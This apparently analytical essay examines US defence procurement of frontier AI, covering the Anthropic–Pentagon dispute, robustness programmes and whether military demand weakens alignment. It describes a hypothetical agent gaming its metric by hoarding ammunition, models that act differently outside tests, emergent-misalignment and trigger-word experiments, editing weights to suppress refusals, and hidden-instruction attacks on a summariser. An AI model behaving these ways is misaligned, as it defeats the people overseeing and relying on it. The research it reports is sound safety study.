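Meeting the definition isn't enough for exclusion, because the secretary must also decide that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures won't work. The Pentagon itself wants many of these refusals, since a summariser that guesses at an army unit is useless to it. The case also concerned a restriction that the Pentagon had expressly rejected, so a later court could limit the ruling to such disputes.

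These protections are real, but all except the last depend on the Pentagon agreeing with the lab about which refusals are useful. The Pentagon has asked for "minimal refusal rates", so it may not agree for long. The majority also approved Hegseth's clean break without requiring him to examine particular uses, so the duty to consider milder measures may not restrain a future secretary much.

A careful lab could list the refusals it has trained into a military model and ask the Pentagon to accept them in writing. This would help the Pentagon understand what it was buying, but no list would be complete, because general training in caution produces refusals that nobody planned. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found this with the commercial Claude in 2025. The safest course for the lab would be to remove as much caution as possible from the military version, which might include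 caution that kept the summariser from trusting a doubtful source.

The ruling also makes it riskier for labs to disclose their restrictions than to hide them, although a law against supply-chain risks should encourage disclosure. Anthropic got into trouble over limits that it stated openly and had no technical means of enforcing. Another lab with the same scruples might sign the "any lawful use" clause and train its limits into the model instead. The majority's definition covers hidden limits too, but the government can act on them only if it finds out.

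### Ordering a lab to supply

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the government compel a supplier rather than shut it out. The president can require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and to fill it before other customers' orders. Someone who wilfully disobeys can face a fine or up to a year in prison. Trump used the act in 2020 to press General Motors to make ventilators.

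Lin treated Hegseth's threat to use the act as evidence that Hegseth didn't believe his own designation, because using the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security. The two ideas aren't quite contradictory, since a military has more to fear from a supplier it distrusts when it needs the product more. But it makes little sense for a military to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying it with new models.

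Hegseth never issued such an order, so no court has had to decide how much one could require. The simplest use of an order would have been to change the contract. Claude Gov's usage limits are only contractual, so removing them would have immediately changed what the Pentagon could do, without any change to the model. Even this might have failed, because the government's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.

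An order to retrain Claude would be harder to enforce. The act doesn't cover employment contracts, so researchers could resign rather than do the work. Those who stayed could do everything the order required and still produce a poor model, and the Pentagon would struggle to prove that they hadn't tried. Compulsion works best for things a company can already provide, such as access, computing capacity or information.

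The act has done most for AI safety as a way to get information from companies. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required companies training the largest models to report their plans and the results of their safety tests. The requirement covered the labs' main models, which the Pentagon has seldom managed to influence as a customer, and it didn't require the government to buy anything. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

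### The White House accord

The Trump administration has since sought something similar by agreement. On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), by Reuters, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

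The accord could matter more to safety than any clause in a Pentagon contract, because auditors examining a company's controls can look beyond the version it sells to the military. But the accord is also much easier to abandon. A company that misses a voluntary deadline breaks no law, although one that sells to the government may hesitate to provoke it after what happened to Anthropic. That concern may have helped persuade the companies to sign, or they may simply have thought the commitments demanded little of them. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may have to start with whatever controls each company has chosen.

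## The argument that defence demand increases investment in robustness

One argument for selling AI to militaries is that it makes AI more robust for everyone. An army has enemies who will try to fool its systems, so it needs models that keep working under attack. It pays for that robustness, and labs do their own research to win its business. Since a lab's products share most of their development, the results also reach the model the public uses. The best precedent is the Minuteman missile, whose builders got component makers to change their working methods.

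If any of these steps fails, defence demand will change civilian models little. The military's need is the easiest step to support, and the labs' response is the hardest.

### The need and the money

Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described the danger at an event covered in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). An attacker who knows how an image-recognition model works can design a sticker that makes the model mistake a tank for a school bus. Noise added to sensor data can also break a model. An enemy attacking the summariser would hide words in messages it expects the unit to intercept.

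Nobody knows how well such tricks would work in a war. Researchers have mostly tried them in simulations or under controlled conditions, and DARPA says the risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel who runs a DARPA programme on the problem, says nobody has a well-developed way to test the systems already in use. So the Pentagon has deployed AI without finding out how well it resists attack. The military's need for robustness becomes demand only when buyers reject fragile systems, and a commander under pressure to field AI quickly may not reject one.

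DARPA has paid for robustness research directly, though. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) sought defences against broad categories of attack, because most existing defences stopped only one kind. According to DARPA's *GARD*, researchers from IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago and elsewhere produced a public test platform, a software library and a set of images for testing sticker attacks. The library already existed, and GARD paid to develop it further (DARPA 2021). Intel and Georgia Tech led another team on a four-year contract that Intel (2020) described only as "multimillion-dollar".

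DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. Turek said that Google researchers had helped create some of the new algorithms. Google therefore has the clearest link to GARD of any frontier developer, but this isn't evidence that any of the work went into Gemini. Much of GARD dealt with image recognition, and defences against stickers don't carry over easily to a model that reads intercepted messages.

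Bastian's programme, SABER, concentrates on attack. DARPA is assembling a red team for it that will attack military AI in realistic conditions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) discusses tests on a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and on a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The team has to consider several sensors at once, since a sticker that fools a camera may do nothing to a lidar. The team will also get different amounts of information about its targets, which should show how much an enemy gains from inside knowledge.

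The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, may well make software safer, but it didn't make language models harder to fool. Teams built systems that use AI to find and repair flaws in ordinary software. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, and they also found 18 real flaws. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied models, so the labs contributed more to this defence project than they gained from it.

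Britain announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with £8.2 million of government money to start. Its founding partners included the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and two universities.

| Programme | Known funding | Participants | Results | Link to frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | $10 million requested for fiscal 2024 | IBM, Intel, Google Research, universities and others | Public tools and new defences | Google researchers took part; use in Gemini not shown |
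| SABER | Contracts of $4 million and $3.9 million | Kitware, BAE Systems and others | Work still under way | None shown |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million in prizes | University and company teams | Open-source systems that repair software | Labs supplied models |
| Britain's laboratory | £8.2 million at launch | Government bodies, universities | Research on attacks and defences | No frontier lab among the founding partners |

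Kitware (2026) describes one of the two SABER contracts, under which its work is due to last two years. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) describes the other.

These are small sums. GARD's $10 million was less than a thousandth of what the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems two years later, and DARPA asked for nothing more for GARD in fiscal 2025 because the programme was ending. DARPA spends much more on AI generally. By its own count, it had invested over $2 billion since 2018 in its AI Next campaign, and the 2025 budget request included $310 million for a successor aimed at trustworthy AI. Some of that money presumably supports robustness, but the totals don't show how much.

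Defence money has come closest to frontier models through university research. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) acknowledges support from DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Army Research Office. Papers like this show every lab, for free, how its models can be broken, and give it a good reason to fix them. Zico Kolter, one of the paper's authors, joined OpenAI's board the following year. But the National Science Foundation also funded the work, and a non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, provided computing, so the researchers might have done it without military money.

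### Whether labs would add their own money

Public research money "crowds in" private research if companies respond by spending more of their own, and "crowds out" private research if they spend less. Crowding in can happen when the government pays for a laboratory that a company also uses for civilian projects, but if skilled people are scarce, a government project may crowd out private research by taking them from other work. Frontier AI seems vulnerable to crowding out because few people can do the research and labs compete to hire them.

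Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that government-funded research crowds in private research. They studied 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years, and separately followed French companies from 1980 to 2015. Because governments may fund research in industries that were about to expand anyway, they used changes in each country's total defence research budget, which tend to follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and assigned each industry a fixed share of that budget. A surge in military research after an attack brings far more money to aerospace than to textiles, largely regardless of which industry had better ideas that year.

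"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" estimates that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads companies to raise their own research spending by 5% to 6%. In the American aerospace industry, $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 led to about $1.9 billion of extra private research. This is good evidence that defence research doesn't usually just replace research that companies would have done anyway.

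The estimate is much less informative about a frontier lab. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year of its own money on research and receives $100 million from the Pentagon. Another $10 million from the Pentagon would increase its government funding by 10%, so the estimate, taken literally, implies that the lab would add about $500 million of its own, which no sensible lab would do. The estimate is an average across industries, and it does not hold for a company whose defence funding is tiny compared with its own budget.

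Other studies are less encouraging. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined changes in American research budgets since the Second World War. Private research rose after defence research funding increased, but the rise later reversed. They found little evidence that defence funding produced a lasting gain in productivity within 15 years, whereas civilian research funding did. Secrecy may be part of the reason, and defence money also goes more to developing products than to basic research. However, their estimates for defence are imprecise, and the benefits may take longer to appear.

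Atanassov and Nanda (2026), in *Crowding-out Innovation*, used unexpected military build-ups between 1950 and 2014 to study how total defence spending affects innovation. A large unexpected increase (one standard deviation) was followed three years later by about 4% fewer patents at listed American companies. They think government borrowing made it harder for companies to finance research, since the fall was larger among companies that depended on outside finance. Innovation rose in military-related industries, though. A few AI contracts are far too small to disturb credit markets, so the fall in patents is more relevant to rearmament as a whole than to the Pentagon's dealings with labs.

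### What a company expects to sell afterwards

A research contract can be worth much more to a company than the money it pays if the company expects a production contract to follow. Cioaca (2025) tested this in a chapter of *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* written with Sharon Belenzon, matching $4.2 trillion of federal contracts, from civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon, to listed companies. On average, an extra $10 million in research contracts led a company to spend $5.3 million more of its own money on research.

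Their explanation is that the company hopes to win the production contract without competing for it. In 2021, for example, Blue Origin offered to spend up to $2 billion of its own money to stay in NASA's contest to develop a lander for the Moon. Officials seldom write down promises of production contracts, so the evidence for them is indirect. The extra spending showed up in scientific papers and the hiring of eminent scientists, but not in patents. It also shrank over time, as the government increasingly separated research contracts from production contracts. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, likewise found that the private returns were linked to later production only when large or vertically integrated firms won the work without competition.

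A lab resembles the firms that responded most, because it is large and both develops and sells its model. The Pentagon's prototype agreements can also lead to production agreements. But the Pentagon has promised not to rely on a single AI supplier again, so the winner of a research contest can't expect all the later work. The prize is also small, since defence accounts for little of any lab's sales. Blue Origin, by contrast, was competing for billions of dollars from the main customer for Moon landers, and Mowery reports that the federal government paid for nearly a quarter of all research in the semiconductor industry in the late 1950s.

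The way a military describes what it wants also matters. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied two kinds of research competition that the US Air Force ran side by side for small companies. In a conventional competition, the Air Force named the product, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In an open one, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the highest-scoring ones won. Howell and colleagues compared companies just above the cutoff with those just below it, since the two groups should be similar apart from the award.

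They focused on 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award.

| Outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Later military contract outside the programme | 11.4 points more likely | No positive effect |
| Later venture capital investment | 12 points more likely | No positive effect |
| At least one patent | 8.9 points more likely | No positive effect |
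| Another award from the same programme | No effect | More likely |

Jason Rathje, one of the researchers, worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in showing that its reform succeeded. But the study's design is strong, and conventional awards with less specific topics also led to more patenting. For AI, this suggests that the Pentagon should ask for a model that resists hidden instructions and let companies work out how to build it, rather than order a particular filter. A bank is also more likely to want a model developed this way. The lesson about money applies less well to AI, because an Air Force award could help an unknown start-up attract investors, but the leading labs don't need that help.

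None of these studies measured robustness. A lab could respond to a defence contract by doing more research, but devote all of that research to making the model faster.

### Which improvements reach everyone

Civilian customers also want models that resist hidden instructions, so labs would probably have worked on this anyway. Defence money might bring the work forward by some months. Improvements that only the military wants will mostly stay in military versions. Defence demand can therefore add most by funding improvements that would benefit the public but that few civilian customers will pay for.

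Military demand could increase investment in protecting a model's weights. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the lab can't get it back. Much of the harm would fall on people who have never bought anything from the lab, so a bank choosing between two models has little reason to pay extra for the one whose weights are harder to steal. A military customer does, because an enemy with the weights could search them for weaknesses in private and use what it found in battle.

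One protection is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A thief could copy it in 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at a megabyte per second, which would give the lab a good chance of noticing. The model's answers are mostly text, which takes up little data, so a limit can still leave enough capacity for ordinary customers.

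Anthropic announced a control of this kind in May 2025, two months before its Pentagon contract. It acted under its own safety policy and aimed mainly to stop non-state attackers. So labs do protect weights without a military telling them to, but they may not protect them well enough to keep out a major intelligence service. Doing that could require isolated networks, specially built hardware and strict limits on which employees can access the weights. These measures slow research, and a lab that adopts them when its rivals don't may fall behind.

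A military customer could make up for some of that cost, especially if it imposed the same rule on every lab. At present, though, classified work mainly protects the copy that the military uses. The Pentagon can lock that copy in a secure data centre while a nearly identical one sits on the lab's computers, where many researchers need access to it. An enemy would go after the lab's copy because it is the easier target. Each additional site that holds the weights also needs guarding.

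The security rules for labs that Congress ordered in Section 1513 could close this gap. If the Pentagon applied the strictest level to a lab's main model and refused to buy from labs that didn't meet it, civilians would benefit greatly without paying for it. But the Pentagon would have to risk losing access to a leading model, and the Orange Book failed partly because officials wouldn't take that kind of risk. Weight security is still the improvement most likely to spread from defence work, because the military and commercial versions of a model are so alike.

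### A robust model with the wrong aim

Even if all this investment happened, it might do little for alignment. An army might train an AI agent to manage ammunition and score it on how rarely a depot runs out. The agent could learn to hoard, holding back shells that units at the front need. Making it more robust would stop forged orders and jammed signals from disrupting it, so it would hoard more reliably. A fragile agent with the same fault might break down early enough for someone to investigate.

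Robustness and alignment overlap. If anyone can use a clever prompt to bypass a model's limits, those limits are of little use, however well the lab trained them. A model that follows its user rather than a stranger's hidden message is both more robust and better aligned.

But the overlap is smaller for a military than for the public. On a public service, the attacker may be the user, who wants help making a weapon or breaking into a bank account. Users of a classified network have security clearances, so an attacker is more likely to be someone who hid instructions in a document they are reading. A military therefore has a strong interest in a model that resists hidden instructions and a weaker interest in one that resists its own users. A cleared user can still be a spy, and Congress did tell the Pentagon to guard against jailbreaks as well. But the Pentagon has also asked for "minimal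 refusal rates", which would leave a model with fewer limits to protect from jailbreaks.

### What obedience covers

Defenders of military demand can reply that armed forces care a great deal about control. An officer wants a system that does what the officer meant, stays within its orders and stops when told to. One of the AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 is that systems should be "governable", meaning that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon that can't complete an engagement as its operators intended must break off or ask them for further instructions. These are in effect alignment requirements. The stakes are higher than for a civilian company's agent, because a weapon that exceeds its instructions may kill the wrong people or start a war.

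This reply covers a large part of alignment, but some important parts are missing.

| What a well-aligned model does | Does a military want it? |
|---|---|
| Does what an authorised user meant | Yes |
| Ignores instructions from outsiders | Yes |
| Stops when ordered to | Yes |
| Behaves the same when nobody is checking | Yes, but tests can easily miss a failure |
| Refuses a clearly unlawful order | In principle, but the military may not want the model to judge |
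| Keeps to its developer's limits | Only the limits the military has accepted |

Armies don't want pure obedience even from soldiers, who have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. A model that carries out any order from an authorised user removes that check. If a general told ten analysts to compile files on the government's domestic opponents, one of them might refuse or tell a lawyer. A fully obedient summariser would do the work of all ten without objecting. But a model that refuses too readily could misread a lawful order and fail soldiers in an emergency, which commanders have good reason to fear.

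The chain of command also provides little guidance on how a model should treat people outside it. Law and orders protect civilians to some extent, and most professional militaries take their duty to do so seriously. But a model's obedience protects civilians only as well as its orders do.

The largest shared interest is in a model that behaves well outside tests as well as during them. A military would be in great danger if its model followed orders throughout its trials and then pursued some other aim in a war. GARD and SABER don't address this, because both deal with enemies attacking a model from outside. Finding a fault in the model's own aims takes different research, and a military that wants it would have to pay for it separately or persuade the labs to keep doing it themselves.

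## The argument that defence demand weakens alignment work

Critics of military AI contracts argue that the contracts could make models less aligned in four ways. Military buyers reward speed more than testing. They ask labs to remove refusals and limits. If a lab declines, a rival takes the work, so every lab has a reason to agree. And secrecy keeps outside researchers from learning what went wrong.

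Some of this could harm only the military's own version of a model. Harm to a lab's general alignment research would be more serious, because that research shapes the models everyone else uses, but there is much less evidence of that harm.

### A buyer in a hurry

In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth said the risks of delay outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" and told the Pentagon to favour labs that deliver a new model within 30 days of its public release. Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* reported that some people at Anthropic feared the military would trust models before they were ready for the battlefield, and that people would die as a result.

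Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had warned of this nine months earlier in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), arguing that the push for military AI was lowering the level of risk that people accept from a machine. They drew a comparison with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped invent formal risk analysis during the Cold War. He proposed that a person's risk of death from nuclear power should be no more than about 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly the risk of everyday life. He thought that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it.

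According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI labs now write their own safety frameworks, promise to avoid "catastrophe" without attaching a number to it, and cite a race with China as a reason to deploy quickly. The labs also borrow engineering terms, such as "safety case", and change their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A general test of a model's abilities can't support such an argument because it doesn't specify a use.

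Engineers often quantify these requirements with four safety integrity levels. A system at the lowest level may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level 0.001% to 0.01%. The commander who wants serious errors in fewer than 1% of summaries is asking for slightly more than the lowest level requires.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a good case that the Pentagon has accepted weak assurance. Their example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate these models. It tested general capabilities instead of starting from established defence practice, and the Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for rapid experimentation.

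But their paper gives less support to the claim about alignment, because they think the labs' focus on alignment is part of the problem. In their view, alignment researchers worry about what a system is trying to do and neglect the hazards it creates. A lab could follow their advice by moving people out of alignment research. In January 2026 a cabinet secretary, rather than a lab, lowered the threshold, and at least one lab objected.

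They also reject human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That makes sense for a weapon, but it is too strict for the summariser, where the alternative is a tired analyst who also misses things.

Defenders of military contracts reply that commercial customers want reliable models too. A law firm that finds invented cases in a brief will complain, and the lab will try to fix the fault for everyone. Such complaints protect the main model against common, visible faults but do less about rare ones, which a law firm is as likely as an army to miss.

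Commercial customers also want new models quickly, and labs were rushing to release them before the Pentagon became a customer. Hegseth's 30-day period starts at public release, so his rule mainly limits the time for testing the military version. It doesn't directly shorten the alignment work a lab does before release.

### Versions that refuse less

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude Gov as "less prone to refuse" work that the company prohibits for civilians, such as military operations and threat analysis. An addendum to the usage policy also lets agencies analyse foreign intelligence that they collected lawfully.

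Nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly what else it changed. The company publishes a constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave, and uses it in training. But the blog post *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment* (2026) quotes the constitution's warning that some specialised models "don't fully fit this constitution". *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) notes that it isn't clear what Claude Gov's version says. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but its announcement gives no results.

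OpenAI says it does not supply the Pentagon with "guardrails off" models and that it refused to remove key safeguards to improve performance. It also says other labs have reduced or removed theirs. It made these claims while defending its contract against comparisons with Anthropic's, and it offered no evidence.

Making a model refuse less does not always make it less safe, because some refusals protect nobody, such as refusing to open a secret report for an analyst with clearance to read it.

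The military also has a real grievance when a model refuses to help an officer understand a terrorist tactic. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model seemed likely to refuse. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 answered 4.2% of them, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 39.2%, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 66.7%. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general ones look unsuitable. Since they chose questions likely to be refused, refusals should be much rarer in ordinary staff work.

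FitzGerald and colleagues then edited the weights of one of their own models to suppress its refusals, and measured what else changed. The table shows five of the versions they tested, and its last three columns give the change in score relative to the unedited model.

| Strength of the edit | Veterans' questions answered | Military tasks | General tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | – | – | – |
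| Moderate | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| Strong | 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% | −15.8% |
| Very strong | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |
| Strongest | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% | −21.8% |

The moderate edit hardly affected performance on military tasks but made the model noticeably worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. When FitzGerald and colleagues examined the mistakes of heavily edited models, they found that the reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often. An intelligence unit that checked only whether the model now answered its questions would miss these errors.

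The study recommends leaving the unwanted refusals out of post-training from the start while keeping other safety behaviour. A lab can do this for its own military version. A military that downloads an open-weight model has to redo much of the post-training itself or accept the damage from editing the model. The study measured only refusals and task scores, so it doesn't show whether the edited models also became deceptive or hostile.

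### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) looked for that kind of change in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time on new requests.

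On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. When someone said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then used two methods to adjust the model's internal activity as it ran and push it towards honesty. Both raised the honesty score above its original level, but the model still gave misaligned answers more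 than 20% of the time.

A gentler training schedule may not help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. They also found that the misalignment varied across questions, so a short test could easily miss it.

The control experiments by Betley and colleagues are the most useful part of their work for judging military models. The last column lists the closest military equivalent of each kind of training.

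| What the model learned to do | Broad misalignment? | Closest military equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code without warning the user | Yes, 20% of answers | An enemy plants faulty examples in the training data |
| Write the same code when the user asks for it for a legitimate reason | No similar effect | Building cyber weapons for an authorised unit |
| Comply with harmful requests | No similar effect | Removing refusals |
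| Give risky financial advice (the Llama experiment) | Yes, 40.7% of answers | Learning from reckless plans |

Betley and colleagues think the difference lies in the intent the examples imply. A model that secretly puts a flaw into a customer's program is working against the customer, whereas giving the same flaw to a security teacher is helpful. Most of what the Pentagon wants is like helping the teacher, because an authorised user asks for something dangerous, gives a lawful reason and gets it. So these experiments are mildly reassuring about Claude Gov and similar models, and people who cite them as proof that military fine-tuning corrupts a model have overlooked the control experiments.

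Real military data could still cause trouble. If a contractor collects messages meant to deceive an enemy and deletes the classified explanation of each operation, the model would learn from thousands of unexplained lies. Old intelligence reports also contain honest mistakes. Betley and colleagues cite another team's finding that training on incorrect human-written data caused broad misalignment, although it tended to make the model incoherent too.

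Such faults could be hard to find. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when a certain word appeared. They also found that models gave more misaligned answers when a question had the same format as the training data. A model fine-tuned on intelligence reports might therefore pass a test in conversational English and fail when the question is formatted like a report. The unit should test its summariser in both formats.

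No one has published such an experiment on real military data. Any side effects would stay mostly in the military version, as long as the lab kept that version's weights and training data out of its main model.

### A race for one contract

The worry about replacement is that only the lab that is replaced bears the burden of safety. A simple model can show how a race to the bottom on safety depends on what labs stand to gain and lose.

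Two labs compete for a contract that would bring the winner $50 million a year in margin. To please the buyer, each can give up a share *c* of its safety effort, meaning its testing, trained-in limits and alignment research. A lab's chance of winning is its concession divided by the sum of both labs' concessions, so a lab that gives up twice as much as its rival wins two times in three. But giving up all its safety effort would cost a lab $500 million a year through lost civilian customers, accidents and staff departures, and smaller concessions would cost proportionally less.

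When both labs have conceded the same share, *c*, conceding slightly more raises a lab's chance of winning at a rate of 1/(4*c*). Each lab stops when the marginal expected gain, $50 million/(4*c*), equals the marginal cost, $500 million, at *c* = 2.5%. Each lab is then as likely to win as if neither had conceded anything, but it expects to make $12.5 million after its losses instead of $25 million, and both labs have less safety.

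If *n* labs compete with *V* at stake, and giving up all safety effort would cost a lab *b*, each lab gives up a fraction *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*b*) of its safety effort. The table applies this formula to four cases.

| Case | At stake (*V*) | Cost of giving up all safety effort (*b*) | Share each lab gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs, as above | $50 million | $500 million | 2.5% |
| Four labs | $50 million | $500 million | 1.9% |
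| Two labs, and the loser also loses $450 million of other business | $500 million | $500 million | 25% |
| Two labs, which can cut safety in the military version alone | $50 million | $50 million | 25%, in that version only |

Labs cut safety most when the revenue at stake is large compared with the revenue they would lose elsewhere by cutting it. This partly supports the reply that defence revenue is too small to matter, because a small contract leads to only small safety cuts in the main model. But the reply fails if the government can also scare away a lab's other customers, as it did with Anthropic. Judge Henderson warned that every replacement supplier would have to choose between accepting the Pentagon's terms and being labelled as Anthropic was. The reply also doesn't apply to the military version, because civilian customers never see the safety cuts made there.

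The model exaggerates the race in one respect, because its buyer cares only about concessions. Suppose the buyer also gives each lab credit for the quality of its AI model, worth as much as a 5% concession. Neither lab gives up anything in the first case, but each still gives up 20% in the third. If the buyer rejected any AI model without good test evidence, the labs would compete to supply that evidence.

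### What rival labs did after February 2026

In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading labs to accept military use of their models for "all lawful purposes". A senior official argued that Anthropic's two limits left a lot of grey area and that negotiating each use was unworkable. As the race model would predict, OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's refusal, and by May most of the leading labs had accepted some version of the Pentagon's terms.

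The model accounts less well for what the labs conceded. OpenAI conceded the main contract term but kept its filters, and said that security-cleared alignment researchers would stay involved. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. In the model, common terms remove the reward for undercutting a rival, but they protect safety only if they include real limits. Google accepted weaker limits two months later.

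Anthropic doesn't fit the model. It stood to lose far more than its contract and still refused to drop its two limits. Its owners and staff may value the limits for their own sake, a motive the model leaves out. Its sales rose strongly afterwards, mostly for other reasons, so the refusal may have cost it less than expected.

Nothing in this episode shows a lab cutting its alignment research. Agreeing to a contract clause takes up lawyers' time rather than researchers'. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". His complaint was about how well OpenAI's safeguards restrict the military. Even if he was right, OpenAI could have weak safeguards on one contract and still have a strong research programme.

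OpenAI defends its decision by arguing that a lab that stays away loses its influence. It says that the armed forces need good models and that its own researchers can improve the safeguards from inside. Anthropic had also sought military work and was proud to be the first lab on classified networks. Since its exclusion, it has been much less able to learn how its models fail there. Google similarly lost its say over Project Maven when it left.

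This is a good argument for taking part, but a lab that would never leave can only give advice, which the Pentagon can ignore. Anthropic also had some influence from outside. Its refusal drew public attention to surveillance terms that would otherwise have stayed in private drafts, and OpenAI tightened its own surveillance wording three days after signing.

### What employees did

The race model includes the risk of losing staff, because labs compete for a small number of researchers who can easily find other jobs. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter against the Pentagon's demands. They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together", according to Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*. Under the model, this was the right request, since no lab loses a contract to a rival if all of them refuse,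 but their leaders didn't follow it.

On 9 March, the day Anthropic sued, a group of Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting it. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counts 37 signatories, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Despite the headline, they signed as individuals. They warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. Employees of both companies filed another brief in the appeals court in April. MLex's *OpenAI, Google employees support Anthropic's AI 'red lines'* (2026) summarises the second brief's argument that the technical concerns behind Anthropic's limits were legitimate and the risks "profound".

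OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned in protest at the company's Pentagon deal, according to Nolan. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

These protests show that some senior people objected strongly, and that a military contract can lead staff to leave a lab. They are weak evidence about alignment research. Kalinowski worked on hardware, most of the signatories kept their jobs, and 900 people are a tiny fraction of Google's workforce. No whole alignment team is publicly known to have left a lab over a defence contract, which would be a much greater loss.

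### Failures that outsiders can't study

Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military AI combines the company's secrecy about how it built the model with the military's secrecy about how it uses the model. The magazine Reason complains that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the constitutions of its government models. It also quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, who thinks xAI is worse because it has released so little about its models' values in general.

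Alignment researchers often learn from failures that nobody at the lab was looking for. Betley and colleagues, who worked mainly at a small research group and at universities, could discover emergent misalignment in GPT-4o because OpenAI let outside customers fine-tune it. They couldn't have run the same experiment on Claude Gov. If the intelligence unit's summariser started inventing sources after an update, an analyst might report it to a superior, who might tell the platform company. The lab might hear about it months later, without the classified documents that triggered it. Other labs, whose models might have the same fault, would probably never hear about it.

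Outsiders can instead study the commercial version of a model, which shares most of its training with the military one. They can find general weaknesses this way, but not faults that come from the military fine-tuning. OpenAI's cleared researchers can see more, but can't publish much of it. Military testers can also look for faults in secret, and the Pentagon's robustness programmes already pay some of them to do so.

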